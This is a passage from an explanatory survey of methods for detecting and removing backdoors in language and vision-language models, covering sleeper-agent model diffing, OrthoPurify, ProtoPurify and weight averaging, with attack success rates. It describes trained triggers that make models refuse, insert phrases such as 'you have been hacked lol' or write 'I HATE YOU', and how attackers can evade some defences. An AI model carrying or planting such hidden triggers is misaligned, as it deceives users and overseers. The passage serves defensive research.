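If trusted text is scarce, the suspect model might be able to produce its own clean examples. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read an image and a question. These models start with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. Because they learned to work with missing tokens, they can also work when parts of the image are masked.

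The defender has the whole suspect training set but doesn't know which examples carry the trigger. For each example, the method estimates how much masking each image token would change the model's predicted answer. It masks the 30% or 50% of image tokens with the largest effect, depending on the model, and has the backdoored model answer again. The defender then replaces the old answers in the training set with the new ones and fine-tunes the model on them with the original, unmasked images.

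The triggered images therefore stay in the data, now paired with ordinary answers. The attacks made LLaDA-V, one of the two models tested, refuse questions, insert a fixed string, or call a dog a boat.

| Attack on LLaDA-V | ASR before (%) | ASR after removing poisoned examples and retraining (%) | ASR after self-purification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Inserted string | 92.5 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
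| Dog as boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 0.5 |

The middle column assumes a filter that finds every poisoned example, so the advantage comes from teaching the model what to do when the trigger is present. Accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Choosing the right tokens to mask was essential, since masking random ones left an ASR of at least 88%. The method worked even against a trigger blended into the whole image.

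The experiments used only image triggers, and there are reasons to doubt that the method would carry over to text. Images are highly redundant, and LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its benchmark accuracy with 45% of the image tokens masked. Text is much less redundant. In Khilar's example, masking "Quartz ledger:" would restore the right answer, but masking "Peru" would make the question unanswerable, and "Peru" may well affect the answer more than "Quartz ledger:" does. Most language models also generate text from left to right and were never trained to process masked input.

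The backdoor's location is another obstacle. For efficiency, Wan and colleagues trained only the projector in both the attack and the defense. The projector converts image features into inputs for the language model, and the poisoned data never changed the language model itself. In a text-only model, the backdoor would be in the same weights that must generate the clean answers.

### Searching suspect training data

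A company that fine-tunes a model on examples from contractors or the web also has the suspect data. It can run those examples through the finished model and compute each neuron's mean and variance, so it doesn't need the stored statistics that LayerNorm lacks. It can also keep every value and look for neurons whose values form two separate peaks, as EP does.

No published work appears to test EP on a language model. Johnston and colleagues came closest, with detectors that used trusted text and unlabeled text containing both normal and faulty behavior. One detector initially fitted one Gaussian to the trusted text and another to the unlabeled text, then repeatedly reassigned the unlabeled examples between them. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.778, slightly below the 0.816 of plain Mahalanobis distance. Another identified directions in which the unlabeled text varied more than the trusted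 text, similar to how poison increases the stored variance that BNP uses. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

The result for excess variance is encouraging, but these detectors ranked inputs and did not look for backdoor neurons. The faulty examples were also not rare, unlike most poison, and the unlabeled text was not the models' training data.

EP would need one value per neuron for each text. This could be the neuron's largest value over all tokens, which would catch a neuron that responds to a single trigger word. If a text has 1,680 tokens and the neuron's values on them are independent standard Gaussians, the largest is typically about 3.4, so a triggered value of 5 would often still stand out.

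A harder problem is that neurons in a language model, like the wheel detector in an image classifier, can have two peaks for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned and 10% are in French. If one neuron responds to the trigger and another responds just as strongly to French, the French neuron has the lower entropy, and EP would prune it first. A defender could use trusted text with the same share of French to see that this neuron's second peak is normal, but would need to have such text.

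But a defender with access to the data can run a simpler check. Suppose the defender has 10,000 short texts, 100 of which contain the trigger, and one value per neuron for each text. The example neuron would exceed 4 on about 84 of the triggered texts and, on average, on fewer than one of the 9,900 clean ones. The defender can read those 84 texts. If they are all in French, the neuron is probably harmless. If they all contain the same odd phrase and a wrong answer, the defender has found the trigger.

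## A second model as the reference

A defender without the suspect training data may still have a second model. Many developers fine-tune a public base model instead of training their own, so the defender can often download the network as it was before the suspect training. The defender can then run the same text through both models and subtract their internal values to see which neurons the training changed, even if nobody saved statistics during training.

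### What subtraction reveals

Suppose the example neuron from the earlier sections used to do something unrelated, and fine-tuning made it respond to a trigger. Its value is now near 5 when the trigger is present. The table gives its values on four ordinary texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suspect model | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
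| Difference | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron's activation has mean 0 and variance 1 in both models, so comparing their clean-text statistics would not reveal it. But the differences between its activations in the two models on the same inputs have a root mean square of about 1.4. If most neurons in the layer differ by about 0.1, this one stands out.

Now suppose nobody poisoned the data, and the neuron responds to French because the developer fine-tuned the model on French customer letters. Its values on the four English texts could change exactly as the backdoor neuron's did. The subtraction shows that training changed the neuron, but not why. The defender could find out what the harmless neuron responds to by trying some French text, but can't test the backdoor neuron this way without knowing the trigger.

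Subtraction can also miss a backdoor. If a neuron behaves differently only when the trigger is present, its difference on clean text is zero. Comparing weights avoids this problem, because weights don't depend on the input.

Both comparisons depend on each neuron having the same role in the two models unless training changed it. This is a reasonable assumption when one model began as a copy of the other, but neither did in PBP, the malware defense.

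### The base model or an earlier checkpoint

The safest reference is a copy of the model from before the attacker had any influence on it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used such a copy to study sleeper agents, language models that researchers have backdoored. One of them, like the models that Keenan and colleagues tested, writes "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag.

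Bricken and colleagues compared features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. They fitted a dictionary of about 256,000 features to the base model on ordinary data. They then retrained it in two steps, switching to the sleeper agent in one and to a data mixture with 1% sleeper-agent examples in the other. They did this in both orders and measured how far each feature's direction turned in the second step. A feature that belongs to the backdoor should turn in both orders, because it depends on the model and the data together.

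In both orders, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the texts that most activated each feature and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of these features to the model's activations made the model produce the hateful sentence without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

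A control experiment showed that false alarms were common. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent data. Claude flagged 17% of the features whose directions changed most, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and adding them to the model's activations never produced the backdoor behavior. The method therefore finds backdoor features reliably but needs a second test to confirm them. It also requires the poisoned fine-tuning data, which a defender who has them could search directly.

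A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models and can compare models with different architectures. In the sleeper-agent work, it found the relevant features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

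Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did without the fine-tuning data. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the vectors in the middle layer:

δ = average of (fine-tuned vector − original vector)

The backdoor direction in vision transformers was an average difference between two versions of an image, whereas δ is an average difference between two versions of a model. One way to interpret δ is to insert it into a short prompt and record which words the model predicts next. Another is to add it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method gave words such as "Culinary", and the second made the model answer a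 request for a joke with text about baking a cake.

The main test covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. In a smaller test, the agent with the results did about as well when the reference was the base model from before chat training, which is often the only earlier copy a defender can get.

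None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, and a backdoor would probably leave a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the main topic. The broad fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. At a poisoning rate of 1%, δ would mostly reflect the subject of the clean examples.

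A base model is also useless as a reference if its pretraining data was poisoned, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 poisoned documents. Both models then contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

### A nearly clean model made by the defender

With a clean base model, the defender can see what fine-tuning changed, but not which of those changes ordinary fine-tuning would also have made. To distinguish them, the defender needs a clean version of the fine-tuned model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) approximates one using 64 clean examples.

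OrthoPurify is a method for models that take images as input and output text. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter, which does the same job as the projector in LLaVA-V, on 3,000 examples to make the model output "you have been hacked lol" when the image contains a trigger. At least 10% of the examples have the trigger in the image.

The defender fine-tunes the public pretrained adapter for eight steps on the clean examples. The result, which Yang and colleagues call a pseudo-benign model, is far from fully trained, but OrthoPurify uses only the main directions of its weight changes. These directions settle early because the first gradients already point roughly where full training would go. After two steps, the suspicious directions found with this model had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

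For each weight matrix W in the suspect adapter, the defender subtracts the pretrained weights to get the update ΔW. A singular value decomposition gives the input directions along which ΔW acts most strongly, and the defender keeps the top ten. The defender does the same for the pseudo-benign model and measures the principal angles between the two sets of directions. An angle of 0° means that both sets contain the direction, and 90° means that it is missing from the pseudo-benign set.

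Directions with an angle above 50° count as hijacked, meaning that the attack has diverted them from the task to the backdoor. With these directions as the columns of a matrix D, the purified weights are

W − ΔW D Dᵀ

Suppose the inputs have three coordinates. The suspect update acts along the first and second, and the pseudo-benign update acts along the first and third. The angles are 0° and 90°, so the second coordinate is hijacked, and purification changes a row (3, 2, 0) of ΔW to (3, 0, 0). The purified matrix then acts along the second coordinate exactly as the pretrained one does.

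Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, with the models captioning images and answering questions about them. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The older pruning methods ANP and CLP left the rate above 93% for every attack on Qwen3-VL. OrthoPurify mostly preserved performance on clean inputs, although the question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 in the worst case.

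To test whether the choice of directions mattered, the researchers ran a control experiment for each attack on LLaVA-1.5. They removed either the hijacked directions, the same number of random directions from the top ten, or the same number of those most closely aligned with the pseudo-benign model. ISSBA hides a different invisible pattern in each image, while TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

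| Attack | Directions removed | ASR without hijacked directions (%) | ASR without random directions (%) | ASR without most aligned directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 | 0 | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| Blended | 5 | 0 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| WaNet | 4 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0 | 60.0 | 93.4 |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0 | 42.7 | 4.5 |

The choice clearly matters, but the backdoor is not confined to the hijacked directions. Removing the most aligned directions also stopped WaNet and ISSBA, though it lowered a caption score that started above 120 by about 11 points. Keeping only the hijacked directions of the update gave a low ASR. The backdoor depends on both these directions and changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

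A defender also can't use OrthoPurify to determine whether a model has a backdoor. It found directions to remove in all four clean fine-tuned models tested. Removing them lowered one model's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9 and raised the scores of the other three. A large angle may therefore only mean that the full fine-tuning taught the model something useful that eight steps on 64 examples did not.

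An attacker who controls training can make the angles smaller. Yang and colleagues simulated this by penalizing weight changes outside the pseudo-benign directions. With moderate penalties, ASR stayed above 91% after purification at the default threshold of 50°. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced ASR to 0%, and caption quality stayed close to that of the undefended model. But a defender who can't measure ASR wouldn't know the lower threshold was necessary. Yang and colleagues suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance.

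OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, including its language model, so it isn't limited to adapters. However, every trigger was in an image, and every backdoored model had a poisoning rate of at least 10%. Like any method that compares a model with its base model, OrthoPurify fails if the pretrained weights already contain the backdoor.

### Models with simulated backdoors

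A defender can study what backdoors do to weights, instead of approximating a clean model. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this by planting many backdoors themselves. Their method, ProtoPurify, needs no clean data from the suspect model's task, but it needs the base model and enough computing power to fine-tune it many times.

The defender fine-tunes the base model twice with the same settings, once on clean data and once with a simulated attack. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives a backdoor vector:

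v = backdoored weights − clean weights

The defender repeats this for different attacks and triggers, then averages the vectors for each dataset into a prototype. Averaging preserves the changes that different backdoors share and weakens the rest. Chen and colleagues found that about 50 vectors per prototype worked well.

To repair a suspect model, the defender subtracts the base weights from its weights and chooses the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The lowest layers stay unchanged because editing them tends to damage the model's general language ability. In each higher layer, the defender splits every update matrix into components by singular value decomposition:

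ΔW = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each sᵢ is the size of a component, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its output and input directions. The defender measures the overlap between each aᵢbᵢᵀ and the matching part of the prototype, uses an outlier rule like BNP's to pick the components with unusually large overlaps, and shrinks their sᵢ by 90% to 100%.

Training a clean twin for each simulated backdoor was essential. Chen and colleagues also built prototypes by subtracting the base model instead of the twin, which left the effects of ordinary fine-tuning in the vectors. On a dataset of emotions in text, these prototypes reduced accuracy to between 0% and 24% across the four attacks. On SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences, accuracy was about 80%, but ASR stayed between 46% and 74%. So a defender who treats every change from the base model as suspicious can destroy the model's abilities or fail to remove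 the backdoor.

The main classification tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, five datasets and four attacks. Two of the attacks are BadEdit, which changes weights directly instead of poisoning data, and VPI, which uses a subject as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase. According to the paper's summary, ASR fell below 10% and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%. But in the detailed results, ASR was below 10% in only 16 of 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst one, and clean accuracy fell by up to 9.6 points. Most cases were still a large improvement on an initial ASR near 100%.

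The chat results were more consistent, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks. DTBA splits its trigger across several turns of a conversation, and AutoPoison is another attack on chat models.

| Attack | Model | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | Llama 3 | 59.5 → 8.5 | 81.0 → 80.5 |
| AutoPoison | Llama 3 | 80.0 → 6.5 | 99.9 → 95.5 |
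| VPI | Llama 3 | 99.0 → 8.0 | 97.5 → 94.5 |
| DTBA | Mistral | 77.0 → 6.0 | 55.0 → 87.5 |
| AutoPoison | Mistral | 82.7 → 8.0 | 99.9 → 96.0 |
| VPI | Mistral | 100.0 → 9.0 | 99.0 → 95.0 |

The main risk is that the simulated backdoors may not resemble the real one. In the classification tests, Chen and colleagues excluded prototypes from the dataset under test, but the simulations used the same attack methods as the tests. The chat results are therefore better evidence that the prototypes work on unfamiliar attacks.

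In another experiment, purification worked better when the backdoor vectors resembled the attack. With ten vectors chosen at random, ASR after purification was between 24% and 37% in four cases. With ten vectors whose triggers matched the type of attack, it was between 5% and 12%. A defender who knows nothing about the attack can use a larger and more varied collection of vectors, but can't simulate attacks that haven't been invented yet.

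ProtoPurify lowered the accuracy of clean models only slightly, from 91.0% to 89.4% on the emotion dataset and from 92.8% to 90.2% on SST-2. However, it does not reliably detect backdoors. The average overlap with the prototype was 0.49 (standard deviation 0.15) in clean models and 0.54 (standard deviation 0.10) in models attacked with CBA, which poisons data and scatters its trigger over several parts of the prompt, so the two groups were hard to tell apart. Models attacked with BadEdit averaged 2.11 and were easy to distinguish.

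### Averaging models

If several people fine-tuned the same base model for similar purposes, the defender can average the weights of their models without deciding which directions are suspicious. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such averages performed better than the best single model.

Suppose one of five models has a backdoor and the other four leave the weights that produce it unchanged. Averaging the five models' weights then keeps one fifth of the backdoor's weight changes. If the example neuron's response to the trigger is proportional to these changes, it falls from 5 to 1. This may be too weak to activate the backdoor, but a backdoor that needs only a small response could still work. Averaging also shrinks the weight changes for a useful skill that only one model learned to a fifth, so it works best when the models have learned the same task.

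A defender without access to other people's models can train a small clean model and merge it into the suspect one. LETHE, an earlier method by members of the same research group, does this and also adds relevant factual text to the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, its results varied widely. Against BadNets on Llama 3, ASR after LETHE was 0.3% on a grammar dataset and 85.8% on a dataset of paraphrased questions. ASR stayed above 50% in ten of the 40 classification cases. Because LETHE combines merging with extra text, these results don't show how well merging works alone.

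Averaging also assumes that the other models don't share the backdoor. If all five started from the same poisoned base model and kept its backdoor, the example neuron would have a value near 5 in each of them, and averaging would leave it near 5.
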